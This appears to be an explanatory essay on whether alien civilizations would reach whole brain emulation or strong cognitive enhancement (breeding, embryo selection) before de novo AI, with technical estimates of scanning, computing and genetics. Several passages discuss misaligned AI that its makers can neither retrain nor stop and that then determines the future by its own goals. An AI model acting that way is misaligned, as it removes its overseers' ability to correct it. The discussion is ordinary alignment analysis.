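# Whether alien civilizations would reach brain emulation or cognitive enhancement before artificial intelligence

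## The question and the terms it needs

A civilization could develop minds more capable than those evolution gave it by engineering a mind from scratch (de novo AI), copying existing brains into computers (whole brain emulation), or making its own members smarter (cognitive enhancement). The order in which it achieves these may determine whether its values continue to shape its future, because a copied or enhanced brain already has values, while an engineered mind has to acquire them. Humanity is the only civilization anyone can study, and which of the three it will achieve first is still unknown, so claims about what other species would do rest on arguments about technical difficulty and on guesses.

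### The three routes

De novo AI is a machine mind that its makers engineer or train from scratch, without copying any particular brain. Today's large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, are one example. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes another, neuromorphic AI, which borrows working principles from biology without reproducing the biological detail. It counts as de novo because it borrows from brains in general rather than copying a particular one.

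Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in detail and running a computer model of it that works as the original did. An emulation is a mind running as such a model. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A brain can be treated as a system whose state x(t) changes by some rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if its internal workings also match, meaning that F and f are the same rule once the states of one system are translated one-to-one into the states of the other.

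Taken strictly, that definition rules out brain emulation. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between a brain and its emulation can grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does only what the original might have done.

Their roadmap also rests on the hypothesis that an emulator needs little understanding of how thought arises. It needs a connectome (a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them), other low-level detail about the parts, and the local rules that determine the brain's next state from its current one. These rules together make up the f of the definition, and Sandberg and Bostrom call all of them update rules. The term also has a narrower sense, covering only the rules by which neurons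 and synapses change with experience, which learning and memory depend on. If the hypothesis holds, a civilization could copy a mind's values without knowing where they are in the brain.

Cognitive enhancement means raising the intelligence of biological minds through breeding, embryo selection, gene editing, drugs or implants. The term includes mild effects such as those of coffee, but the question here is about strong enhancement, which produces minds well beyond the most capable the species had before.

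Arrival order refers to whether a civilization first reaches emulation, strong enhancement or human-level de novo AI. For aliens, "human-level" has to mean the level of the aliens who build the AI. An early biological route is an arrival order in which emulation or strong enhancement comes before de novo AI.

### Why the order might matter

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers want. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* illustrates it with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot that this would include his food. The more powerful the system, the more harm a careless wish can do. An intelligent system also need not have decent goals. According to Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), an AI could have the sole final aim of calculating digits of pi or making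 paper clips, and such an AI would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Nobody knows how to write code that measures human flourishing, whereas a programmer can count digits of pi in a few lines.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that even if a superintelligent AI wanted to follow instructions, people would struggle to instruct it sensibly because its intelligence would so far exceed theirs.

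A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from its makers' and which they cannot correct. Makers can fix an AI with the wrong goals if they can still retrain it, but one they can neither retrain nor stop may determine the future according to its own goals.

Emulation seems to avoid this problem. Bostrom thinks that a sufficiently faithful copy would keep the beliefs, desires and personality of the person copied, without anyone having to write those desires down first. An enhanced child likewise grows up with the kind of brain its species has. Another reason Bostrom favours enhancement is that more competent people would oversee the building of AI better. He favours it even though they would also build AI sooner.

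An early biological route would, at most, preserve a civilization's existing values, which may not be good. Humans themselves are "far from reliably human-friendly", according to the Cambridge article. A cruel species that copied itself faithfully would copy its cruelty too.

### Soares's guess and his ranking

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would "wildly guess" that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He admits to having little argument for this figure. He has a sense that alignment is hard but not extremely hard, and he suspects that a fair number of species are smarter, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. A hive-mind species, for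 instance, would have less need to rush. He would be inclined to guess lower, except that humans, the one example we have, seem bent on destroying themselves.

Elsewhere in the essay, Soares imagines a humanity that can never build superintelligence and puts the chance that aliens or their machines eventually overpower it at 80 percent, with 50 points for evolved aliens and 30 for misaligned AI that aliens built. A third of 80 is about 27, so the split roughly follows from the guess. It also shows that, in his picture, a dead species' AI survives and expands.

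Michael Garrett is much gloomier. His 2024 paper in *Acta Astronautica* is the basis for The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* (2024). Garrett describes nations ceding power to competing autonomous systems that wage war on an unprecedented scale, and estimates in an article on EarthSky that a technological civilization might typically last less than 100 years. In that scenario the AI perishes too. The two figures measure different things, and neither is based on data about any other civilization.

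Soares also ranks the futures that different minds would create. Humans with an aligned superintelligence come first, then humans who never build one, then a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem, and last a misaligned AI of the sort humans are likely to build. He expects a large drop in value at each step, and he gives several reasons for the last drop, which is the one that bears on arrival order.

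The main reason aliens' goals are more likely than an AI's to overlap with ours is that evolution shaped both them and us, by favouring whatever persists and spreads. AI developers select for skill at tasks they have chosen, and the resulting goals could be almost anything. Soares also expects those goals to be simple, which would lead to a uniform future, with the universe full of one kind of molecular trinket. He traces human concern for strangers to the fact that our ancestors depended on more than their kin, could not calculate the exact advantage of each good turn, and developed too fast for natural selection to trim the concern back. Some aliens will have had a similar history, but he thinks AI training is much less likely to reproduce it.

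He is about 90 percent sure that fewer than one in a hundred randomly produced superintelligent AIs would be conscious. He gives odds of only one to two, or one to three, that many advanced alien species are conscious, so he expects most alien futures to be middling by human standards rather than wonderful.

The ranking is weaker than it looks. Partly shared values can make an outcome worse, because a species that cares about some of the same things as we do might want less of them. Soares concedes that conscious aliens probably produce the worst futures as well as the best, and that his preference for evolved aliens could easily be mistaken. His account of AI training also fits a game-playing program better than the leading models of 2026, which first learn from a vast body of human writing and so have some connection to human values that he did not weigh in that comparison. *Longtermist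 implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* reports little progress on whether other spacefaring civilizations would create more or less value than humanity's descendants, with most discussions stopping after a few arguments.

Soares judges every future by broad-minded human standards. Whether an alien civilization's *own* values survive is a separate question, and the ranking explains only why a human might care about the answer.

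### Three questions

The hope that an early biological route protects a civilization's values breaks into three questions:

1. How often does an early biological route come first?
2. Do the resulting minds keep their makers' values?
3. Do those values survive the second transition, the later arrival of de novo AI in a civilization that already has emulated or enhanced minds?

Experts have disagreed sharply about emulation even on Earth. Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran a survey that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to the notes to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, none of the respondents from the hundred most cited AI authors chose emulation, while 46 percent of those at conferences on artificial general intelligence did. Bostrom expects work on emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produces even a crude copy of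 a brain, which affects how often the biological routes would come before AI. He also expects the first crude copies to be distorted, "human-ish" minds, which affects what those routes would preserve.

Let p be the share of civilizations that take an early biological route, k the chance that their new minds keep the old values, and s the chance that those values then survive the second transition. Let a be the chance that a civilization that builds AI first keeps its values. The share of civilizations whose values last is then p × k × s + (1 − p) × a, so the early route helps only if k × s is larger than a.

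This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose two thirds of AI-first civilizations keep their values. The figure is Soares's, and it is generous here because he gave it for the share of all advanced species that escape destruction, which is a lower bar. If k and s are each 80 percent, their product is 64 percent, and the biological route does slightly worse than going straight to AI. If only a tenth of AI-first civilizations keep their values, the same 64 percent is more than six times as high. How much arrival order matters therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which Soares was guessing at.

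### Hard cases

If a species' ordinary members are born smarter than any human, and it builds de novo AI before it has edited a gene or scanned a brain, it still counts as reaching AI first. Enhancement is a change from a species' own starting point, and this species has made none. If native intelligence counted as enhancement, humans would count as enhanced compared with chimpanzees, and so would every species able to build a computer. A species born smarter than humans may well handle alignment better, which is part of Soares's reason for optimism, but it still has to give its AI values.

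**An emulation built by an AI that came first** is still an emulation, because the definition concerns how the model works, not who made it. It does not count as an early biological route, because a de novo AI already exists by the time the copy runs. If that AI is misaligned, the copied mind runs only as long as this serves the AI's goals.

A civilization that reached emulation with the help of software less generally capable than itself would still have taken the biological route. Such software can help considerably. Better microscopes and AI-driven tracing cut the cost of mapping a neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The classification is less clear if software does most of the research but trails its makers at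 a few other tasks, and no definition will make it much clearer.

**A model trained on recordings of brain activity** is closely related to an example that Zanichelli and colleagues discuss, a language model trained on someone's diary. That model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like.

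Brain recordings contain much more information, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters uniquely, because different inner workings can fit the same data. They grade models on features such as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change, and reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the original's neurons. A network with arbitrary wiring that only learns to predict the recordings is at the simulation end of that scale and counts as de novo AI. If its builders start from the connectome of the recorded brain and reproduce how its parts act on one another, it begins to qualify as an emulation. The distinction matters for values because an imitation is most likely to fail in situations unlike its training data, and a mind much more powerful than the original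 would encounter many such situations.

If a civilization reaches emulation first and then edits the emulation until little of the original is left, the order of arrival does not change. Two of Sandberg and Bostrom's success levels, devised to grade copying, also give a rough way to judge what the edited mind has become. An *individual* emulation behaves more like the brain it came from than like any other. A *species-generic* one shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, but isn't recognisable as any particular individual. A mind edited from the individual level to the species-generic level is no longer the original person, but may still have its species' values. A mind that meets neither standard is an emulation only in origin, and its makers face the alignment problem again, because they chose its motives through their edits and cannot be sure they chose well.

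## How a brain would be emulated

Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation into three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The most precise count covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 164 trillion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The resources needed to copy a brain depend mostly on how much detail the copy must include, which nobody knows yet.

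### Levels of detail

An emulator can leave out fine detail only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that what happens at the larger scale does not depend on the details of the smaller one. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the currents in its circuits. Turbulent water lacks it, so predicting the large eddies requires tracking the small ones too. If brains also lack it, emulation is probably out of reach.

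The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be modeled and estimates the storage a model of one human brain would need at each. The estimates date from 2008 and are accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

| Level | What the model represents | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract information processing, as in classic AI | unknown |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 |
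| 3 | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged | 50 |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire, and the state of their synapses | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 1 million |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10 million |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes | 100 million |
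| 9 | The location of those complexes within the cell | 1 billion |
| 10 | Single molecules | 310 trillion |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | unknown |

An informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap suggested that emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. John Fiala, who proposed the original version of the list, argued that anything coarser than level 4 would lose what makes one brain different from another. No experiment has since settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call this a central unresolved question.

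Further down the table, emulation requires more computing power but less understanding, because physicists know how molecules move much better than anyone knows what a brain region computes. A civilization with very cheap computers could therefore use computing power to make up for some of its ignorance of neuroscience. But even on high-performance computers, typical simulations of individual atoms cover a few microseconds at most, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

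### Scanning

Scanning kills the brain if it isn't already dead. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. The 2007 workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Researchers who map connectomes now usually ask for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across, because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres wide. With sections 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images, and someone tracing it can lose track of it at any of them.

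Imaging time is the main difficulty. The best electron microscopes use 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million voxels per second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of them, running day and night, would take about four years, or 80 microscope-years, to image a mouse brain at 10 nanometres. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so at the same rate it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years.

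The cost is much less certain. One such instrument costs $0.5 million to $10 million to buy, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. Buying and maintaining enough of them for a human brain would cost roughly $100 billion, though that figure could easily be several times too low. Running one instrument can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour today, and at those rates the same work would cost $1.7 trillion to $8.3 trillion.

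Electron microscopes also show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, such as which receptors it has. Expansion microscopy may do better on both counts. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging it 16 times or more, so that an ordinary light microscope can pick out much smaller structures. They can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins. One demonstration with a standard microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain would take almost 900,000 microscope-years. Faster optics already record about 56 times as many voxels per second, but not yet at a fine enough resolution. Nobody has built a microscope that combines that speed with the necessary resolution, but it would reduce the total to roughly 16,000 microscope-years. At about $200,000 per instrument, a rough estimate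 for the microscopes is a few billion dollars, and every extra round of labelling would add time.

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes for all the world's storage in 2025. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the same report, gives half as much (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues 2025), which is what using one byte per voxel instead of two would produce. Compression can already shrink such images by a factor of 128 without spoiling the later tracing, so storage is a large expense but not an obstacle in principle.

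### Translating the scan into a model

Software then has to align the images, repair damaged or missing sections, follow each neuron from image to image, and find the synapses. Even at $100 per neuron, the cost in recent zebrafish work, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A human connectome is therefore affordable only if machine learning does nearly all of the tracing.

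To turn a finished connectome into a working model, researchers must also estimate the parameters of each neuron and synapse, such as how strongly a signal at a given synapse excites the next cell. The obvious way is to record the living brain's activity before scanning it, then adjust the model until its activity matches. This works for very small animals. In larger brains, light scatters too much for microscopes to see individual cells more than 1 to 1.5 millimetres deep, and the widest recordings from mice cover about one million of the animal's 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable technology that would record all 70 million at once, and recording a whole human brain would be harder still.

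The parameters of a large brain will therefore have to come from its structure. Some evidence suggests this can work. In one part of the mouse cortex, researchers measured the strength of synapses electrically, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. It is unknown whether other properties show up as clearly in the structure. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out in worms, fish larvae and flies, where a laboratory can measure the wiring, chemistry and activity of the same individual, and then to apply the findings to mammals.

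### Running the model

The simplest common neuron model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has one changing quantity, the voltage u across the cell's membrane. It follows

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R I

where I is the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, u₀ the resting voltage and τ the time the voltage takes to leak away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and u resets. This is a level 4 model. At level 5, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, first worked out in 1952 for the giant axon of the squid, track the individual ion channels as well, at a cost of up to a thousand or more operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond, where the simple model needs 4 to 40.

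Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing requirements of two whole-brain models. One uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley channels and has synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

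Nearly all the processing goes into synapses. The more detailed model needs very roughly eight operations to update a synapse, and it updates every synapse 10,000 times per second. With 170 trillion synapses, that makes 8 × 10⁴ × 1.7 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Most of these updates are unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the human cortex fires only about 0.5 to 4 times per second and its synapses change little in between. Software that updated a synapse only when a signal arrived could cut the processing by a few orders of magnitude.

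It would not reduce the memory needed, because the computer has to store the state of a synapse even while the synapse is idle. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one emulation would occupy about 12,000 to 38,000 of them. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an hour of emulated thought would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. These figures are rough too, and they cover only levels 4 and 5. If level 6 proved necessary, an emulation would need about a hundred times as much storage, judging by the roadmap's table.

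The brain model also needs a body, simulated or robotic, and something to perceive. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. A convincing virtual world for all the senses would take a few hundred teraflops, less than a ten-thousandth of the computing the brain model uses.

### Why update rules are harder to get than wiring

Wiring is hard to map because there is so much of it, so more money helps. A laboratory can image fixed tissue for years, and doubling the number of microscopes halves the time needed. Update rules, in the narrower sense that covers learning and memory, are a different kind of problem because they describe how a brain changes over time, and a scan captures it at only one moment.

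These changes happen at several speeds. A synapse that has just been active may respond more or less strongly for some milliseconds or seconds, and fairly simple equations describe this well. Changes that last for hours or days probably underlie learning and memory, and here the best-known rule concerns timing. If neuron A fires shortly before neuron B, the synapse from A to B gets stronger; if A fires shortly after B, it gets weaker. With Δt as the time from A's firing to B's, the usual form is

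Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) for Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) for Δt < 0

where w is the strength of the synapse and the other symbols are constants that experimenters fit to data. The rule is attractively simple, but it fails to predict what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different frequencies. More elaborate rules do better by following several spikes together or the calcium flowing into the cell. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new connections and drop old ones, which changes the wiring diagram itself.

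To find the true rule for how a synapse changes, an experimenter would want to measure its molecular state before and after it takes part in some learning. The methods that show molecular detail at this scale destroy the tissue, so each synapse can be measured only once. Patch-clamp electrodes, each sealed onto a single living cell, can measure how strongly one neuron affects another, but only for a few cells at a time and usually not for long. Much of the chemistry also can't be observed in a living brain. Researchers have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical signalling peptides, but have working sensors for only around 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond and learn.

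A brute-force approach would be to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in many ways, and destroy each one at a chosen moment to see what changed. As a rough guess, a million such measurements would cost around $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed, or whether neurons in a dish learn the way neurons in a brain do.

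The members of a species probably share most of their update rules and differ mainly in their wiring. If so, a civilization would have to discover the rules only once, though it would need a new scan for every mind it copied.

### What a frozen model cannot do

The two models whose requirements Zanichelli and colleagues estimated have no long-term update rules, so they could not form new memories or learn new skills. Such a model might keep the original person's memories, to the extent that wiring and synaptic strengths store them, and might answer a question much as that person would have. But it would be less able to learn than most people with severe amnesia, who can often still pick up a new physical skill.

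Sandberg and Bostrom expect new emulations to need practice with their unfamiliar bodies. Some of what a person knows about standing and walking is in the spinal cord, which a scan of the brain alone leaves out. They suggest that adjusting to a generic spinal cord might take months of subjective time, during which the simulated body would be more or less paralysed. An emulation that couldn't learn would stay more or less paralysed.

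A frozen model would also fail the roadmap's standard for a species-generic emulation, which requires the full learning capacity of the species. The 10 exaflops and 1 to 3 petabytes would therefore support something less than an emulated person. Adding long-term learning might double the memory and multiply the processing by two or three, though this estimate is rough because the learning rules are unknown. Wrong rules could be worse than none, since the errors would accumulate as the emulation learned and might slowly change its character.

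The roadmap proposes a way to test an emulation, at least for animals. An experimenter would train a snail or an insect, scan it, and check whether the emulation remembers the training. The experimenter could then test whether the same emulation can learn something new.

### Sandberg's forecast of 2014

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned these requirements into a forecast. A Monte Carlo model draws the uncertain quantities at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread. In this one, emulation arrives when the last of three things does:

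T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Speeding up any of the three makes no difference unless it is the one that would have come last.

For hardware, the model randomly picks a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then finds the year when that budget buys enough processing power, using a curve fitted to past computing costs that eventually levels off. Serious work on scanning begins within 30 years and takes about a decade, as the Human Genome Project did. Neuroscience starts at the same time, but with a standard deviation of 30 years, compared with 10 for scanning. Sandberg considered neuroscience the hardest of the three to estimate.

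In 100,000 runs of version 1.2 of the model, the median arrival date for emulation was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. These dates exclude the 20 percent of runs in which emulation never arrived because computing never became cheap enough. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the curve levelling off, because this gives computing a minimum price that no later progress can lower. The model reached that price by about 2040. In the runs that failed, growing a brain in a womb would forever remain a cheaper way to produce a mind than making a computer in a factory, even though evolution is unlikely to have found the cheapest possible way to compute. Hanson also complained that the budget never grows, as if the economy had stopped growing too.

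He was responding to an earlier version of the paper. The figures he discussed, a median of 2059 and a 10 percent chance before 2040, come from older data on computing costs, which Sandberg used in versions 1.0 and 1.1 and later moved to an appendix. With those data, 51 percent of runs never reached emulation, so the objection was stronger then. It still applies to version 1.2, which kept the levelling curve and the budget limit.

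However, when Sandberg removed the price floor by using a plain exponential, the median date moved later, to 2115, because that curve follows the slow long-run trend in computing costs and misses the faster progress after 2000. Hanson's point matters more for other worlds than for dates on Earth, because a civilization that lasts ten thousand years has plenty of time to wait for cheaper computers. A model in which a fifth of such civilizations never get them is hard to believe.

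The shares are less reliable than the median. The older data gave 32 percent for hardware, 17 for scanning and 51 for neuroscience, so switching to a different series of computer prices changed which technology usually came last. Sandberg warned that the shares depended heavily on the model, and described the exercise as largely a way of combining his own guesses.

### What the bottleneck looks like now

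Processing power has turned out to be less of a problem than the model suggested, and memory more of one. Sandberg left memory out because he assumed there would be enough of it many years before there was enough processing power. But between 2004 and the mid-2020s, the processing power of leading supercomputers grew about 42,000-fold, while their memory grew only 540-fold. The 2008 roadmap forecast that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a level 4 model. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has 5,400 terabytes, and machines of its class typically cost about $600 million. Its memory is especially fast and expensive, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but the forecast was still far too optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues now identify memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits, but think a very large AI cluster could still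 run a human-scale model.

The 8 percent figure for scanning is probably too low, because the model set no limit on the cost of a scan. At current speeds, the microscopes alone would cost about a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model.

Knowledge is the most serious shortage. Zanichelli and colleagues write that brain models severely lack data and that inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem. No one has faithfully emulated even the roundworm, which has about 300 neurons and a wiring diagram published in 1986. This supports the view that neuroscience will come last. Money also speeds up neuroscience less than the other parts.

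Emulation may arrive with little warning if neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. The field could seem stuck for decades and then succeed within a few years. Because computers would have kept improving in the meantime, a late enough breakthrough could produce thousands of emulations for what one would cost today. If hardware came last instead, there would be more warning, because people would see emulated insects, then mice, then monkeys as computers became powerful enough for each.

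## How a species could raise its own intelligence

Cognitive enhancement can require much less technology than emulation, which needs electron microscopes, enormous computers and a better theory of neurons than anyone has. A farming society could practice selective breeding, the oldest form of enhancement, while embryo selection and gene editing require computers and the ability to read DNA. A method that works without computers could in principle come centuries before any AI.

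### Selective breeding

Breeders pick the individuals that score highest on some trait and let only those reproduce. To do this, they need to know that offspring resemble their parents and have a way to rank the candidates. Farmers improved crops and livestock this way for thousands of years without a theory of genetics.

The breeder's equation predicts the gain in each generation. Write an individual's score as

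P = μ + A + E

where μ is the population average, A is the summed effect of the individual's genes, and E is everything else, such as upbringing, illness and luck. Suppose A and E are unrelated. A child gets half its genes from each parent, so on average its A is midway between theirs. The breeder can't see A, only P. The best straight-line guess is that A equals P − μ multiplied by Var(A)/Var(P), the share of the variation in scores that comes from these gene effects. This share is the heritability, h². A child's expected distance from the average is therefore h² times the average distance of its two parents. Taking the mean over all the selected parents gives

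R = h² × S

where S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents are above their generation's average, and R, the response, is how far their children are above it.

In a bell curve, the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if both parents come from the top tenth, they average about 26 points above the mean (S), or 126. With a heritability of 0.5, their children average about 13 points above the mean (R), or 113, because half of the parents' advantage came from things they don't pass on genetically.

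Ten such generations would add about 130 points. That would take 250 years at 25 years per generation, or 30 years in a species whose generations last three years.

If heritability were 0.3, the gain would fall to 8 points. A society without IQ tests would have to rank people by reputation or success at school. If that ranking had a correlation of 0.5 with real ability, the original 13 points would fall by half, which would still add up to a lot over ten generations.

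The number of children a mother can bear also limits selection. If only the top tenth have children, each couple needs 20 surviving children to keep the population from shrinking. Humans could get the same 13 points by taking mothers from the top half and fathers from the top hundredth. Each mother would then need only four children, though each father would have 200.

### Why 13 points a generation is an upper bound

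Ten generations of selection would gain less than ten times the first generation's 13 points. Parents from the top tenth are more alike genetically than parents chosen at random, so their children vary less and the breeder has less to choose from. In a standard model of a trait that depends on very many genes, this effect alone reduces the second generation's gain to 11 points and later gains to about 10.5, for a total of about 108 after ten generations. A small breeding population also loses variation by chance and becomes inbred. Animal breeders sometimes reach a plateau, where further selection no longer changes the trait.

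That plateau may be a long way off for intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in Nautilus' *Super intelligent humans are coming* that thousands of genes affect intelligence, each very slightly. An excerpt from the essay in Hot Air's *Super-intelligent humans are coming* (2016) puts the total at roughly 10,000 variants and estimates that about 100 extra favourable ones would raise IQ by 15 points. On those figures, a 108-point gain would take about 720 extra favourable variants.

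Harmful side effects might come sooner, because many genes affect more than one trait. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* cites work by Turley and colleagues showing that selection for educational attainment can also shift a second, unselected trait. Among living people, the known side effects look fairly benign. According to Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis based on the state of the art in 2016–17, variants that raise intelligence tend to go with less disease. But this evidence comes from ordinary human variation, and strong selection would soon go beyond that range.

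A person 130 IQ points above average would be almost nine standard deviations from the mean. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10¹⁷ would score that high. IQ tests rank people against one another, so no existing test could measure such a score. Nobody knows whether the effects of genes still add up at that extreme, or whether a brain built that way would work.

### Embryo selection

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA, and implant the embryo with the highest polygenic score for intelligence, a prediction that adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. These estimates come from statistics on a huge number of people who have given both their DNA and their test results, so the clinic doesn't need to know how any variant acts on the brain. A dataset of a million people with a million variants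 each has 10¹² entries, so in practice embryo selection has to come after computers, though it could still come before AI.

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much parents could raise their child's expected IQ by choosing among embryos. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they simulated 10 million couples and assumed that the IQs of embryos from the same parents have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos gives an expected gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

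The 7.5 fits the heritability in the breeding example. Half of the genetic variance in a population is between children of the same parents, and half of 0.5 × 15² is about 56, the square of 7.5. It also assumes that the clinic can predict this genetic part perfectly. If a score explains only a share r² of the variation in test results, the usable spread shrinks to

s = 15 × √(r²/2)

The second column of the table gives the 2014 estimates. The other two columns give those estimates scaled down, using this formula, to match two newer accuracy figures.

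| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom's gain (IQ points) | If r² = 14% | If r² = 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 10 | 5.9 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 13 | 7.6 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | under 65 | under 34 | under 20 |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations | under 130 | under 69 | under 41 |

Both figures come from the geneticist Sasha Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. A large study of siblings estimated that an ideal score of this type could explain at most 14 percent of the variation in IQ, and the score available at the time explained 4.9 percent. Gusev's own simulation of ten embryos also gives 6 points, though he considers ten healthy embryos optimistic.

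Embryos from one couple are siblings, so a score used to choose between them has to predict differences between siblings. Earlier scores looked more accurate because researchers had tested them on unrelated people. Parents with variants linked to success at school also tend to have more money and education, so a score can predict a child's results partly by predicting the child's home. That doesn't help in choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (2019) found that estimates for IQ and educational achievement were on average 60 percent smaller within families than between them, and traced much of the difference to the family's social and economic position. A headline figure such as the 18 percent in King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes differences across a population,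 so it is a poor guide to how well a score can distinguish between embryos.

The 14 percent ceiling may be somewhat too low. It covers only the variants that such studies can measure, and noise in IQ tests makes any genetic score look less accurate. If only 60 percent of the variation in test results reflects lasting ability, the ceiling rises to about 23 percent and the gain from choosing among ten embryos rises to almost 8 points. Gusev argues that 6 points is not much, because one person's results differ by an average of 8 points between tests taken 30 days apart. That comparison is fair for one child, but across a population the noise averages out while an inherited gain remains.

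Actual IVF patients would have gained far less than any of these figures. Some embryos are abnormal, some don't survive freezing, and some fail to implant or end in miscarriage, so the best embryo is often not the one that becomes a child. Branwen modelled these losses in two groups of patients, using the best score available in 2016, and estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points. Scores have improved since, and *How to Make Superbabies* reports that the company Heliospect offered 3 to 7 points. But one round of selection, even from 1,000 embryos, wouldn't produce children well beyond the most capable people alive, so it doesn't count as strong enhancement.

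### Repeated selection on lab-grown germ cells

Selection becomes much more powerful if nobody has to wait for each generation to grow up. Technicians would choose the best embryos in a batch, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom thought each cycle might take six months or less, so ten generations might take about five years. The philosopher Robert Sparrow describes essentially the same procedure in *In vitro eugenics* (2013). MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggests that this procedure might be the only kind of enhancement with large enough effects to change the odds of safe AI, though MIRI could not tell whether it would raise or lower them.

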